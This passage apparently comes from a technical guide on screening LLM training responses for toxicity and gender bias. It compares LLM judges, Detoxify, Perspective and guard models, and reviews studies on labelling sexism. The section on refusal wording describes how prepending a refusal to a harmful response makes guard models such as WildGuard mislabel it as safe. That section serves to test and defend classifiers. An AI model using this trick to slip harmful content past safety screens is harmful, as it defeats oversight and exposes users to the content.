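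Haiku's general strictness doesn't explain the difference either. The researchers adjusted the thresholds so that each of seven language models flagged only as many comments as the raters did. Each model was still 3.3 to 5.1 times as likely to flag an acceptable comment with at least four second-person words as one with none.

The error matters most for comparing groups of texts. Deeper replies address people more often, so Haiku's labels made toxicity seem to rise by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, while by the raters' labels it fell by 0.12 points. Showing Haiku the comment that each reply answered made the false rise larger.

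A developer could make the same mistake when comparing stories with coding answers. If a group has base rate $\pi$, and the judge has recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$ on that group, the share it flags is

$$m = r\pi + f(1 - \pi)$$

Suppose a judge catches a share $r$ of toxic examples and wrongly flags a share $f$ of acceptable ones. If both rates are the same in two groups, the difference in flags is $(r - f)$ times the true difference, so it is smaller but has the same direction as long as $r$ is larger than $f$. If the rates differ between groups, the flags can differ even when the groups are equally toxic. In an invented example, 1% of stories and 1% of coding answers are toxic, and the judge catches 80% of them in both groups. If it wrongly flags 4% of acceptable stories but 1% of acceptable coding answers, it will flag 4.8% of the stories and 1.8% of the coding answers.

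High agreement with raters doesn't guarantee that a model's labels will show the right trend. Yue and Vance proved that labels from a model with a kappa of 0.9 could show anything from a fall of 1.30 points per reply level to a rise of 1.65. In one of their samples, Haiku's 0–100 ratings agreed with the raters better than the open model Gemma did (0.31 against 0.26), but of the two, only Gemma got the direction of the trend right.

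The problem with "you" may not affect instruction data much. Haiku also over-flagged the word on Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia talk pages, but not in a set of conversations between people and chatbots. A developer should still check for other features that raise a judge's false-positive rate, such as fiction, medical vocabulary or the names of social groups.

### Two models on the same text

Comparing two models needs no annotators, which makes it a cheap first check. Zhao and colleagues published enough counts for WildChat to calculate how well Detoxify and OpenAI's moderation tool agreed:

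| | User turns | Chatbot turns |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by Detoxify | 8.12% | 3.91% |
| Flagged by OpenAI moderation | 6.05% | 5.18% |
| Flagged by both | 3.73% | 2.50% |
| Flagged by at least one | 10.46% | 6.58% |
| Overlap (both, as a share of at least one) | 36% | 38% |
| Raw agreement | 93% | 96% |
| Kappa | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Both tools flagged only a little over a third of the turns that at least one of them flagged. Their different flagging rates explain only part of this disagreement, since at those rates kappa for user turns could have reached about 0.84 if all of OpenAI's flags had been among Detoxify's.

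The tools probably disagree because they measure different things. OpenAI's tool put 88.5% of the user turns it flagged in its sexual category. Detoxify's main score measures rudeness, and according to its documentation, it rates swearing as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". Detoxify could therefore miss politely worded erotica, and OpenAI's tool could leave a friendly message full of swear words unflagged. This would also fit Zhao and colleagues' finding that most flags from only one tool were correct.

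The overlap gives a rough estimate of how many toxic turns both tools missed. If all their flags were correct and they missed toxic turns independently, the true rate among chatbot turns would be $3.91 \times 5.18 / 2.50$, or 8.1%. About 1.5% of chatbot turns would then be toxic but flagged by neither. This estimate would be too high if some flags were wrong, and too low if the tools tended to miss the same turns, as tools trained on similar text probably do.

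*ShareChat* applied the same two tools to responses from five chatbots, with the same Detoxify threshold of 0.1:

| Chatbot | Responses flagged by Detoxify | Responses flagged by OpenAI moderation |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Perplexity | 0.5% | 1.8% |
| Grok | 3.7% | 6.3% |
| Gemini | 1.3% | 3.7% |
| Claude | 6.4% | 3.1% |
| All | 1.6% | 3.2% |

Claude had the highest rate of toxic responses of the five models by Detoxify's labels, but by OpenAI's labels its rate was half of Grok's and close to ChatGPT's. Only 946 of the 142,808 conversations were with Claude, so its figures are imprecise, but the choice of tool clearly affects which model looks worst. A developer choosing a model to generate responses could pick a different one depending on the classifier.

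*ShareChat* doesn't report how many responses both tools flagged, so readers can't calculate kappa. If both tools scored the same responses, their overlap can't have been more than 50%, because Detoxify flagged only half as many as OpenAI's tool. In both datasets, Detoxify flagged more user turns than OpenAI's tool but fewer chatbot turns. The number of prompts a tool flags is therefore a poor guide to how strict it will be on the responses.

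Agreement between two models is weak evidence that they are right. Detoxify and Perspective were both trained on Jigsaw's data, so they would probably agree often and make some of the same mistakes. Disagreement is more useful because it identifies responses worth showing to a person.

### Long responses

Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of a text, or about 85 English words. Hartmann and colleagues note that this limit is missing from its published documentation. A typical Alpaca response fits within the limit, since the average is 65 tokens, but the average response in *ShareChat* has 1,115 tokens. Perspective's score can't reflect abuse that appears after the first 501 characters.

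Splitting a long response into sections and scoring each one solves this problem but produces more false positives. HaloGuard's developers suggest overlapping sections, with a flag for the whole text if any section is unsafe. Their smaller guard wrongly flags 4.3% of safe English prompts. If it had that error rate on each of four sections, and the errors were independent, it would wrongly flag

$$1 - (1 - 0.043)^4 \approx 16\%$$

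of safe texts. Real errors within one response are likely to go together, so the rate would be lower, but it would still rise with length. A developer who splits responses should set the threshold using whole responses of realistic length. Otherwise the screen will remove long stories and detailed explanations more often than short answers that are just as acceptable.

### Refusal wording that looks safe

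Some responses begin by refusing and then give the harmful information anyway. Feng and colleagues found that guard models tend to miss these because of how developers build the training data. In the WildGuardMix dataset, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts are labeled unharmful, and in GR-Train only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled harmful. A guard model trained on such data can learn to treat refusal wording as a sign that a response is safe, without checking the rest.

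Feng and colleagues added only refusal wording to harmful responses and compared the labels from nine guards. The added wording changed WildGuard's label from harmful to unharmful for 38% of the harmful responses in its own test set, counting a response if any of three phrasings had this effect. Adding unrelated sentences changed the label for less than 1%. Within a guard family, smaller models were generally more affected than larger ones.

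Two guard models trained on the Aegis2 dataset, or on data derived from it, changed about 5% of their labels, hardly more than they did with unrelated sentences. Aegis2 includes 5,200 added safe responses that do more than refuse, such as by explaining a danger or offering other help. That variety may be why these guards did better, but the comparison couldn't separate its effect from those of other differences between the guards.

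The simplest precaution for a developer is to include some partial refusals in the test set. It also helps to rescore each response without its opening refusal and send the response to a human reviewer if the label changes. Feng and colleagues reduced the problem inside the guards by suppressing a small number of components linked to it. This cut the average failure rate across seven guards from 16.4% to 3.4%, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary responses, but it requires access to the model's weights.

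### Other languages

A threshold that works in English can fail badly in other languages. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97, so a threshold of 0.5 would miss the Hindi insult.

On its developers' multilingual test, the smaller HaloGuard model wrongly flagged 68.5% of safe prompts in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian languages, compared with between 16% and 23% for English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic-script and European languages. The larger model was only slightly better. A guard with similar error rates on UPDESH's responses in 13 Indian languages would discard most of the acceptable ones.

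The developers attribute this to a shortage of harmful training examples, which they say made up the smallest share of the data in those languages, but their own figures don't support that. Harmful prompts made up 28.7% of the Indic data and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian data, but only 25.4% of the Chinese, Japanese and Korean data, where the guard did far better. The cause could be translation quality, a base model that is weaker in these languages, or something else, so adding harmful examples might not help.

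The HaloGuard report gives no results for RTP-LX, a multilingual benchmark of toxic text, because HaloGuard detects requests for harmful help. HaloGuard's developers say that a prompt that only swears at the model should score close to zero. Someone who wants to remove insults could therefore install a highly rated guard and find that it does not flag them in any language.

### Retraining and the end of Perspective

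Jigsaw retrained Perspective without version numbers or a full record of changes, so the same text could get a different score from one month to the next. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study that rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used set of prompts, with a later version. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which roughly halved the number of toxic prompts. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a well-known benchmark.

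A developer who screens half a dataset in spring and half in autumn could therefore apply two different standards. Rescoring a fixed set of a few hundred responses from time to time would reveal the change. This check is also worthwhile for LLM judges. When Yue and Vance had Haiku label about 60,000 comments a second time, 2.4% of the labels changed.

Perspective stopped accepting new users in February 2026 and closes on December 31. After that, nobody will be able to check an old score or apply the same screen to new data. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 public datasets, so developers can still compare a new tool with Perspective. The archive contains record numbers and scores but not the texts, which users have to get from the original datasets.

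No single tool replaces it. The main options that Hartmann and colleagues consider have different drawbacks:

| Option | What sets the definition | Can a developer keep the same version? |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Jigsaw's competition data | Yes, by keeping a copy of the weights |
| OpenAI moderation | OpenAI's 13 fixed categories | No, OpenAI may change the model behind the same name |
| Open guard models, such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma | A policy in the prompt | Yes, by storing the weights and the exact prompt |

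Detoxify is the most similar to Perspective, so it shares many of Perspective's faults. OpenAI's tool is free and easy to use, but relying on it would again leave developers dependent on one company, which is what made Perspective's closure so disruptive. For screening responses, an open guard model with a stored policy is probably the best starting point, provided that the policy covers insults and the developer tests the model on the languages in the dataset. Hartmann and colleagues also recommend open models with clear versions for new projects, and human labels where possible.

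### When can a model stand in for annotators?

A model can agree with the majority of annotators as often as a person does and still not judge disputed cases well, so this agreement alone is not enough reason to accept it.

If 30% of annotators would call each response in a set toxic, a panel of five will reach a toxic majority on about 16% of the responses. A model that labels them all acceptable therefore matches the panel's majority 84% of the time, while a person drawn from the same population would match it only about 63% of the time. The model looks better than any annotator, but its labels don't record that 30% objected. If those annotators mostly belong to the group that the responses are about, the developer has lost the most important information.

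A model that reliably matches the settled rulings of trained annotators is a fair substitute for them on most responses when the labels are used to enforce a written policy. A single label isn't enough to measure how many people would be offended. An LLM judge's probability can't simply be used instead, since it may measure the model's uncertainty about its answer rather than the share of people who would object.

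The judge should also be compared with more than one person. In the audit by Mishra and colleagues, the judge agreed with the first annotator more closely than the second annotator did, but that may only mean the judge was about as strict as the first annotator.

Before replacing annotators with a model, a developer should compare the model's false-positive and false-negative rates across languages, task types and response lengths. The developer should make the same comparison for a single annotator judged against the others. If the model's errors are concentrated in one group, such as Hindi responses or fiction, people can label that group and the model can label the rest.

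A model that fails these checks can still help to estimate how toxic a dataset is. Yue and Vance's method, Threadsafe, combines a model's labels on every text with human labels on a sample. In the simplest version of this idea, people label a random sample $S$ of $n$ responses out of $N$. With $f_i$ for the model's label and $z_i$ for the human one, each 1 for toxic and 0 for acceptable, the estimated base rate is

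$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S}(z_i - f_i)$$

Suppose a judge flags 3% of a whole dataset. In a random sample of 2,000 responses, it flags 3.4% and people flag 1.4%. The judge's rate in the sample is 2 points too high, so the estimate for the whole dataset is 3% minus 2 points, or 1%. The human labels alone would have given 1.4%, but the judge flagged a larger share of the sample than of the dataset, which suggests that the sample contained a larger share of toxic responses. The estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, but it can be less precise than the human labels alone if the judge's labels correlate weakly with people's.

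Threadsafe improves on this by choosing more of the texts that are hard to predict and adjusting for their higher chance of selection. In simulated audits, a thousand human labels were enough to reject the false rise in toxicity that Haiku had produced.

The correction applies only to totals. A developer can learn from it that two thirds of the judge's flags are probably excess, but not which ones, so someone still has to read the flagged responses or accept that many of the deletions will be mistakes.

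## Labelling gender bias

Gender bias is harder to label than toxicity. A biased response is often polite, and sometimes flattering, so labelers can't rely on offensive language to identify it. A dataset can also be biased even if no single response is. For example, a model might write a thousand stories about engineers in which nearly all the engineers are men, though each story may be unobjectionable. Developers therefore need one test for individual responses and another for the whole dataset.

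### Bias in a single response

*Fifty Shades of Bias* (Hada, Seth et al., 2023) defines gender bias as "the systematic, unequal treatment based on one's gender". In a single response, it can be a stereotype, a demeaning remark or a needless assumption about someone's gender. For example, if a user asks how to request a raise from "my boss", the answer "tell him what you've achieved" assumes that the boss is a man.

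Psychologists have a name for the flattering kind. Glick and Fiske's theory of ambivalent sexism separates hostile sexism, which disparages women, from benevolent sexism, which treats them as pure and in need of men's protection. Benevolent sexism implies that women are weak and less competent, as *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) explains, but people who hold these views think of them as positive. Khursheed, Sawkar and KhudaBukhsh (2026), in *Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament*, used the theory to label old speeches. Each hostile belief has a benevolent counterpart:

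| Subject | Hostile | Benevolent |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Women need men to control them | Men should protect and care for women |
| Ability | Men are more competent in public life | Women are purer and more nurturing |
| Relationships | Women use sex to manipulate men | A man is incomplete without a woman |

A screen for rudeness would miss nearly everything in the last column, because a sentence can be friendly and still biased, as in "Let your husband worry about the mortgage, you do enough already."

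Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *GenderAlign*, built a set of 8,000 dialogues for training chatbots to avoid gender bias, and sorted the biased responses into four categories:

- stereotypes about a gender's traits, roles or abilities
- discriminatory language, including words and pronouns that exclude a gender
- sexism in work and education, where the response excuses or endorses unequal treatment
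- bias against marginalized genders

In all four examples, the response agrees with a prejudiced user, so a labeler who couldn't see the prompt would miss much of the bias. The example for the last category is about gay people, so it concerns sexual orientation rather than gender. A developer who adopts the list should probably give orientation its own label.

Even with written categories, the number of responses judged biased can depend a lot on who labels them and when. *GenderAlign* reports an audit of about 3,000 preferred responses on gender in HH-RLHF, an older dataset for training chatbots to be helpful and harmless. The 2024 preprint lists 293 as biased (9%), while the published version lists 161 (about 5%).

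The word "stereotype" also covers several kinds of belief about a group. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Zakizadeh and Pilehvar, 2025) compared two benchmarks that test whether a language model assigns a higher probability to a stereotypical sentence than to its opposite. One benchmark consists mostly of stereotypes about personality, the other mostly of stereotypes about behavior. Models' scores on the two had a correlation of only 0.33, which rose to 0.45 after the researchers repaired faulty sentences and to 0.67 after they also balanced the kinds of stereotype. Annotators could likewise disagree because they have different kinds of stereotype in mind, so a rubric should give examples of stereotypes about personality, behavior, beliefs and appearance.

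In *Decoding Biases*, Kumar, Sahay and colleagues (2024) gave an LLM judge a scale from 0 (no bias) to 5 (extreme bias). A score of 1 covers responses that acknowledge a stereotype without reinforcing it. A response that corrects a sexist user has to acknowledge the stereotype, so a developer who removed everything above 0 could delete some of the best examples in the dataset.

For screening, yes-or-no questions would be clearer:

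1. Does the response present a generalization about a gender as natural or proper, or agree with one in the prompt?
2. Does it demean people or hold them to a different standard because of their gender?
3. Does it praise or protect a gender in a way that implies less ability or freedom?
4. Does it assume the gender of a real person when the prompt leaves it open?

Swapping the genders and rereading the response helps in doubtful cases. "Let your husband worry about the mortgage" sounds odd to many people when "husband" is changed to "wife", which suggests that the original relies on an assumption about who handles money. The swap is less useful for subjects such as pregnancy, where sex makes a real difference to the answer.

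### When every response passes and the dataset fails

A dataset is biased if its responses treat genders differently overall in ways that the prompts don't call for. Suppose a developer has 100 short stories, 50 about an engineer and 50 about a nurse, and none of the prompts mentions gender. One engineer repairs his neighbor's boiler, and one nurse misses her train. All 100 stories pass the four questions, because the characters are invented and a writer is free to make them men or women. The pronouns for the main characters, in this invented example, are as follows:

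| Role | "He" | "She" | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 46 | 2 | 2 |
| Nurse | 3 | 45 | 2 |
| Total | 49 | 47 | 4 |

Among characters with a gendered pronoun, 96% of the engineers and 6% of the nurses are men. The total numbers of men and women are almost equal, so a developer who counted pronouns without separating the roles would miss this difference.

Whether the engineer stories count as biased depends on the benchmark. If the developer wants equal numbers, 46 men out of 48 is too many. If the benchmark is a workforce in which, say, 85% of engineers are men, chance alone would produce at least 46 men only about 2% of the time, so the stories probably exaggerate even the existing imbalance. The workforce benchmark would make stories resemble the world their readers know, but users usually ask for one story at a time, and most who ask about an engineer would then get a man. Equal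 numbers seem better for invented characters, and workforce figures for text meant to describe the real workforce.

Models can also overrepresent women. The base model in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* portrayed workers as women more often than labor statistics would predict. A developer looking only for missing women would overlook this skew.

### Counting men and women automatically

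Large-scale counting requires a tool that can classify a text as being about a man or a woman. *BOLD* (Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested three such tools on Wikipedia sentences and on text from early language models such as GPT-2. The simplest counts words such as "he", "her", "man" and "girls" and chooses the gender with more. The other two score each word by whether its usual contexts are closer to those of "she" or "he". One then takes a weighted average of the scores, and the other uses the score of the most strongly gendered word.

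Crowd workers labeled 1,020 texts about professions as male, female or neutral. At least three workers labeled each text, and the researchers kept only labels that a majority chose.

| Tool | Same label as the crowd | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 84.7% | 0.88 |
| Weighted average | 89.0% | 0.92 |
| Most gendered word | 91.3% | 0.91 |

When the word counter assigned a gender, it was right at least 96% of the time, but it missed about one in six of the texts that people considered male or female. Its list leaves out words such as "wife" and "mother", so adding them would probably help.

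The validation supports using these tools to measure gender, but it doesn't show that they can detect bias, because nobody asked the crowd workers whether a text was biased. The researchers also checked their sentiment and toxicity tools and found rank correlations of only 0.52 and 0.58. The toxicity tool missed a third of the toxic texts in a sample of 152.

Dhamala and colleagues also warn against treating Wikipedia as a fair benchmark. By word counts, male texts about science and technology jobs outnumbered female ones by 9 to 1 in Wikipedia and by 7.5 to 1 in GPT-2's output. GPT-2 would therefore pass a test that only required it to be no more skewed than Wikipedia.

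### Gender-swapped prompts

A developer can test whether a model gives men and women different advice by changing only the gender in a prompt and comparing the responses. Counting pronouns can't detect this kind of bias. Kumar, Sahay and colleagues had Llama 3 write provocative statements about gender and then rewrite each one with the genders exchanged. They gave both versions to six models.

When a prompt said that a boy was naturally more inclined toward science than a girl, Llama 2 7B objected to the generalization. When the prompt said the reverse, the model began with "Sure" and suggested ways to express the idea. The judge, GPT-4o, gave the responses bias scores of 0 and 3. A sentiment tool scored them 0.990 and 0.995, so comparing their tone would have shown almost no difference.

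There are two ways to average such differences. Let $b(y_i^m)$ and $b(y_i^f)$ be the bias scores of the responses to the male and female versions of prompt $i$:

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(b(y_i^m) - b(y_i^f)\big), \qquad G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|b(y_i^m) - b(y_i^f)\big|$$

$D$ shows whether responses about one gender are more biased overall, but differences in opposite directions cancel out. Mistral 7B averaged 0.88 for both genders, so its $D$ is zero. Its published gap of 0.67 is presumably $G$. However, $G$ will be above zero even for a fair model if its answers vary from one run to the next. A developer should therefore also run the same prompt twice and check whether swapping the gender produces a larger gap than repeating the prompt.

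An existing dataset rarely contains both versions of a prompt, so the developer has to generate new responses. The test then measures the model that wrote the original responses, and its results may not apply to the dataset if people or other filters have since changed those responses.

### Leaders and helpers

Descriptions of people can be biased even when they are equally positive. *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?* (Wan and Chang, 2024) studies agentic language, which presents someone as assertive and in charge, and communal language, which presents someone as caring and helpful. If most reference letters describe women as warm and supportive and men as leaders, the women may be at a disadvantage when they apply for senior jobs, even though both descriptions are compliments.

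For each text, Wan and Chang subtracted the percentage of communal sentences from the percentage of agentic ones. They then averaged these differences for each group of people and calculated the variance between groups. A variance of zero means that every group has the same average, even if that average is very communal.

In one study, word lists, the usual method, correctly classified only 46.65% of test sentences as agentic or communal. A classifier trained on part of the study's own set of 3,724 labeled sentences reached 91.69% on the sentences held out for testing. However, ChatGPT had written these sentences by paraphrasing biographies in one style or the other. Real letters mix the two styles and may be harder to classify.

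Biographies and professor reviews written by ChatGPT, Mistral and Llama 3 had larger gender gaps than those written by people. The same was true of reference letters, but a model also wrote the "human" letters, using detailed biographies. That comparison therefore shows the effect of giving a model more information about the person.

Telling the models to avoid bias lowered the average bias score across gender, race and combinations of the two from 56.8 to 34.0 for Llama 3, but raised it from 45.8 to 57.1 for Mistral. A developer who adds such an instruction to the generation prompt should measure bias again afterward.

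### Ranking statements in *Fifty Shades of Bias*

Yes-or-no labels don't distinguish a mild assumption from an open insult. Hada and colleagues wanted a finer scale, so they had people compare statements. They collected 500 seed sentences, some with gender stereotypes, some that only mentioned a gender and some that mentioned none. They then used GPT-3.5 to convert or complete these, producing 1,000 statements with varying amounts of bias. They also tried generating conversations but dropped them because too many were neutral. They suspected that bias in a conversation needs more context to appear.

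In best-worst scaling, an annotator sees four statements and picks the most and the least biased. An annotator who picks A as the most biased and D as the least has also ranked A above B and C, and both of those above D. The two choices therefore settle five of the six possible comparisons, leaving only B against C.

The researchers made 2,000 sets of four, with each statement in eight sets. At least three people annotated about 64% of the sets, and two people annotated the rest, so each statement received between 16 and 24 judgments. If annotators choose a statement as the most biased $m$ times and as the least biased $l$ times out of $n$ judgments, its score is

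$$s = \frac{m - l}{n}$$

The score $s$ runs from −1 to 1, and the researchers rescaled it to run from 0 to 1. For example, if annotators judged a statement 20 times and chose it as the most biased 12 times and the least biased twice, its score is $s = 0.5$, or 0.75 after rescaling.

Kappa would be a poor measure of quality here, because annotators should disagree when two statements are about equally biased. Instead, the researchers randomly split the annotations for each set into two halves, used each half to score all the statements, and correlated the two sets of scores. The average correlation over 100 random splits was 0.86. The full scores use twice as many judgments, so they should be more reliable, with an estimated reliability of about 0.93 after the standard correction.

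This is impressive for such a subjective label, but the statements varied widely in bias, which made them easier to rank. Scores ranged from 0.02, for a remark about trusting one's sister, to 1, for "A male is the superior gender, unlike the weak and emotional female". Ranking responses with only subtle bias would be harder. All 20 annotators worked at Microsoft Research India, so a different group might rank the statements differently.

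The researchers then compared the human scores with those from several models:

| Model | What it scores | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Gender bias | 0.81 |
| GPT-3.5 | Gender bias | 0.71 |
| Perspective | Identity attack | 0.44 |
| Classifier trained on Chinese text | Gender bias | 0.41 |
| Classifier trained on Reddit comments | Offensiveness | 0.38 |
| Perspective | Toxicity | 0.32 |
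| Perspective | Insult | 0.26 |
| Perspective | Profanity | 0.14 |

Perspective's toxicity score accounts for only about 10% of the variation in the human scores, compared with 66% for GPT-4's. A developer therefore can't rely on a toxicity screen to remove gender bias as well. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had an advantage, though, because their prompts included eight statements with human scores.

GPT-4 was worse at scoring statements whose bias was implicit. One statement blamed a slow trip on a woman who took "forever to get ready". People gave it a bias score of 0.61, but GPT-4 gave it 0.25, with the explanation that the bias was "not too strong". The researchers read GPT-4's explanations for 60 statements and concluded that the explanations were often flawed, even though its scores correlated well with people's.

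Best-worst scaling has two drawbacks for screening. The scores are relative, so they don't provide a cutoff between acceptable and unacceptable responses. Hada and colleagues chose cutoffs by reading the statements, and put 388 of the 1,000 in the most biased group. The method also wastes effort when bias is rare. If 1% of responses are biased, only about 4% of random sets of four contain a biased one, and in the other 96% annotators have to compare unbiased responses. It works better on responses that an earlier screen has flagged, where it can help a developer decide which to review first.

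### Do people agree on what is biased?

In *Decoding Biases*, three crowd workers answered questions about each response, including how biased it was. Their kappas were between 0.01 and 0.20, so they agreed little more than chance would predict. Other studies report much better agreement. Crowd workers in *Towards Fair Rankings* (2025) labeled documents as biased toward men, biased toward women or neutral, after the researchers removed anyone who failed more than a fifth of the test questions. In *From Individuals to Interactions* (2025), four annotators answered narrower questions, such as who the main character was, about 100 generated stories. For *GenderAlign*, trained evaluators ranked responses from most to least biased.

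| Study | Task | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| *Decoding Biases* | Rate bias and tone in a response | 0.01–0.20 |
| *Towards Fair Rankings* | Choose the direction of bias | 0.58 |
| *From Individuals to Interactions* | Answer narrow questions about a story | 0.68–0.71 |
| *GenderAlign* | Rank responses by bias | 0.73 |

These figures aren't strictly comparable, since the tasks and label frequencies differ. The low agreement in *Decoding Biases* doesn't show that people can't label gender bias reliably. *Decoding Biases* deliberately used difficult pairs and told the crowd workers to set aside their personal biases, which is hard to do on request. Training and narrower questions would probably have raised agreement.

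The study's best evidence for its judge comes from comparing whole models. Crowd workers read about 100 pairs of responses to gender-swapped prompts per model, and decided whether each pair conveyed different ideas:

| Model | Pairs with different ideas | Judge's gap | Sentiment gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 26.1% | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| Llama 2 13B | 15.2% | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| Mistral 7B | 9.6% | 0.67 | 0.22 |
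| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.3% | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Llama 2 70B | 9.1% | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 | 5.1% | 0.52 | 0.20 |

The sentiment gap is almost unrelated to the crowd's ranking of the models. The judge's gap gives the same ranking as the crowd, apart from a tie, and Kumar, Sahay and colleagues call this 100% agreement. However, the percentages for the three models in the middle differ by the equivalent of less than one pair, so their order could easily have been different. A judge can also rank models correctly while misjudging many individual responses, and a screen depends on those individual judgements.

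The results for Llama 2 13B show why it matters to test both single responses and pairs. Among the four models with crowd workers' ratings of single responses, both the workers and the judge rated the 13B model's responses the least biased. But when responses were compared in pairs, the 13B model's differed by gender more often than those of any other model except Llama 2 7B.

A guard model may not detect gender bias even when its policy covers it. LlamaGuard 2 still failed to flag biased responses as unsafe after gender bias was added to its hate category.

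### How models label sexism

Khursheed and colleagues tested a much newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 300 British parliamentary speeches about women's political rights. Two researchers each spent about 40 hours labeling the speeches independently, then settled disagreements by discussion. They found hostile sexism in 28 speeches and benevolent sexism in 54, with 16 speeches counted in both groups.

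Claude's flags were usually correct, but it missed more than half of the sexist speeches. The published rates imply these counts:

| | Sexist by the human labels | Flagged by Claude | Flagged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 28 | 14 | 12 |
| Benevolent | 54 | 32 | 25 |

Claude found 46% of the benevolent sexism and 43% of the hostile kind, though one might expect benevolent sexism to be harder to detect. The speeches had a median length of 890 words and were often in archaic English, so Claude might do better on short modern responses. Still, a developer who uses a similar judge should read a sample of the responses it passes.

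A response can also be sexist while supporting women's rights. Claude labeled 6,531 speeches and found sexism in 54% of those that opposed women's representation and 21% of those that supported it. The sexism in the supportive speeches was overwhelmingly of the benevolent type.

*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2025) compares several models' labels for tweets with the majority label from six annotators. GPT-4o mini matched the majority on 79% of English tweets and 81% of Spanish ones. Telling it to answer as someone of a particular gender, age and background lowered both figures by one percentage point. The majority label among men matched that among women on 74% of tweets, and gender had no significant effect on labels after the researchers accounted for the tweet and the annotator. Asking a model to answer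 "as a woman" is therefore a poor substitute for recruiting women, and even a panel of women may not label very differently from a panel of men.

Judges also have trouble with borderline cases. In *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini labeled 200 responses for stereotypes twice, at settings meant to minimize randomness, and changed 6% of its labels. The changes occurred mostly in long responses with scores close to the threshold. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) found that the bias scores people gave rose with a judge's but covered a narrower range, so people may see less bias in a response that a judge scores 4.

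In *DyMT-ESB* (2026), annotators first labeled responses without seeing the judge's answer. Where they and the judge disagreed, they then read the judge's label and reasoning and decided whether the label was acceptable. This second round is useful because it can separate the judge's mistakes from cases where two labels are defensible. The study rightly doesn't count it as agreement, since seeing the judge's answer may have anchored the annotators.

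Some cases may have no single correct label. In *A Matter of Perspective(s)*, Aoyagui, Stemmler and colleagues (2025) collected 101 descriptions of possible everyday sexism from online forums and asked people and models whether each one was sexist. They treated neither set of answers as the truth. "It depends" was a common answer, along with "sexist" and "not sexist", and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave it more than GPT-3 did. A screening form could include "it depends", with a space for the labeler to write what it depends on. If the missing fact is in the prompt, a second labeler can settle the case. Otherwise, the developer has to choose a rule.

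### Accurate statistics

Annotators sometimes flag a response just because it compares the sexes, as they did with the taxi driver figures in BeaverTails. Accurate statistics are worth allowing because the user may have asked for them and because discrimination is hard to discuss without them. For example, one of the texts that Zhang, Zeng and colleagues used to start dialogues says that women hold 11% of executive jobs in the technology industry. A model trained without such facts would learn less about inequality.

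However, a true figure can be used to support a false conclusion. A response might cite the 11% as evidence that women are less suited to leadership, or judge one applicant by an average difference between the sexes. *GenderAlign*'s category for work and education sensibly includes only responses that excuse or endorse the inequality they mention. A labeler can apply the same rule to other statistics by checking what conclusion each one is used to support.

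A dataset can be biased even if every response in it is accurate. For example, it can give a misleading overall picture by often mentioning men's achievements and rarely women's. A developer would have to count the examples by the subject's gender to detect this.

### Sexist characters in fiction

A novelist may need a sexist character, and a story set in 1950 would be less truthful if everyone in it believed in equality. Removing every prejudiced line would also remove stories that criticize prejudice. But training on a response makes the model more likely to produce all of its words, including a sexist character's. Background stereotypes may be a bigger problem than sexist characters, because a story can repeatedly show the mother in the kitchen without anyone seeming sexist.

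Annotators don't always separate describing a stereotype from endorsing it. One statement in *Fifty Shades of Bias* says that a grandfather was kind but told his grandsons that boys don't cry. The "but" suggests disapproval, yet annotators gave the statement a score of 0.65, which put it in the most biased group. They had no instruction to make the distinction, so anyone who wants annotators to make it should say so in the rubric.

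A reasonable rule is to pass a story with a sexist character unless the narration presents the character's view as correct. The developer can then look for background stereotypes by counting who cooks, leads, rescues and gets rescued across all the stories.

### Languages with grammatical gender

English writers can mention an engineer without specifying gender, but Spanish writers usually have to choose between *ingeniero* and *ingeniera*. Hindi verbs often show the speaker's gender, so even a chatbot's statements about itself may need a masculine or feminine form. Defenders of the masculine default say that it is ordinary grammar, makes no claim about anyone's sex and is easier to read than paired forms. Critics reply that readers tend to picture men, and that women have to guess whether a text includes them.

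Mohammadi and colleagues found that annotators were more likely to label Spanish tweets as sexist than English ones, and suggested that grammatical gender makes bias more explicit. Their data can't show that grammatical gender is the cause, because the tweets and annotators also differed between the two languages. About 64% of those who labeled Spanish tweets came from Spanish-speaking countries, while only 24% of those who labeled English tweets came from English-speaking ones.

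An English rule against assuming someone's gender would flag a large share of ordinary Spanish text. Developers of a multilingual dataset would do better to decide with native speakers whether the default masculine is acceptable, and to apply the label only where the response had an equally natural alternative. Counts by role still work if the developer compares roles within the same language.

### Non-binary people

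Many of the tests assume that there are two genders. Kumar, Sahay and colleagues tell the model to assume this in their prompt for swapping genders, and *BOLD* includes only male and female actors in its prompts about gender. Tests with two genders are simpler to run and match most available statistics. They also need fewer examples, because explicitly non-binary characters are rare in most text.

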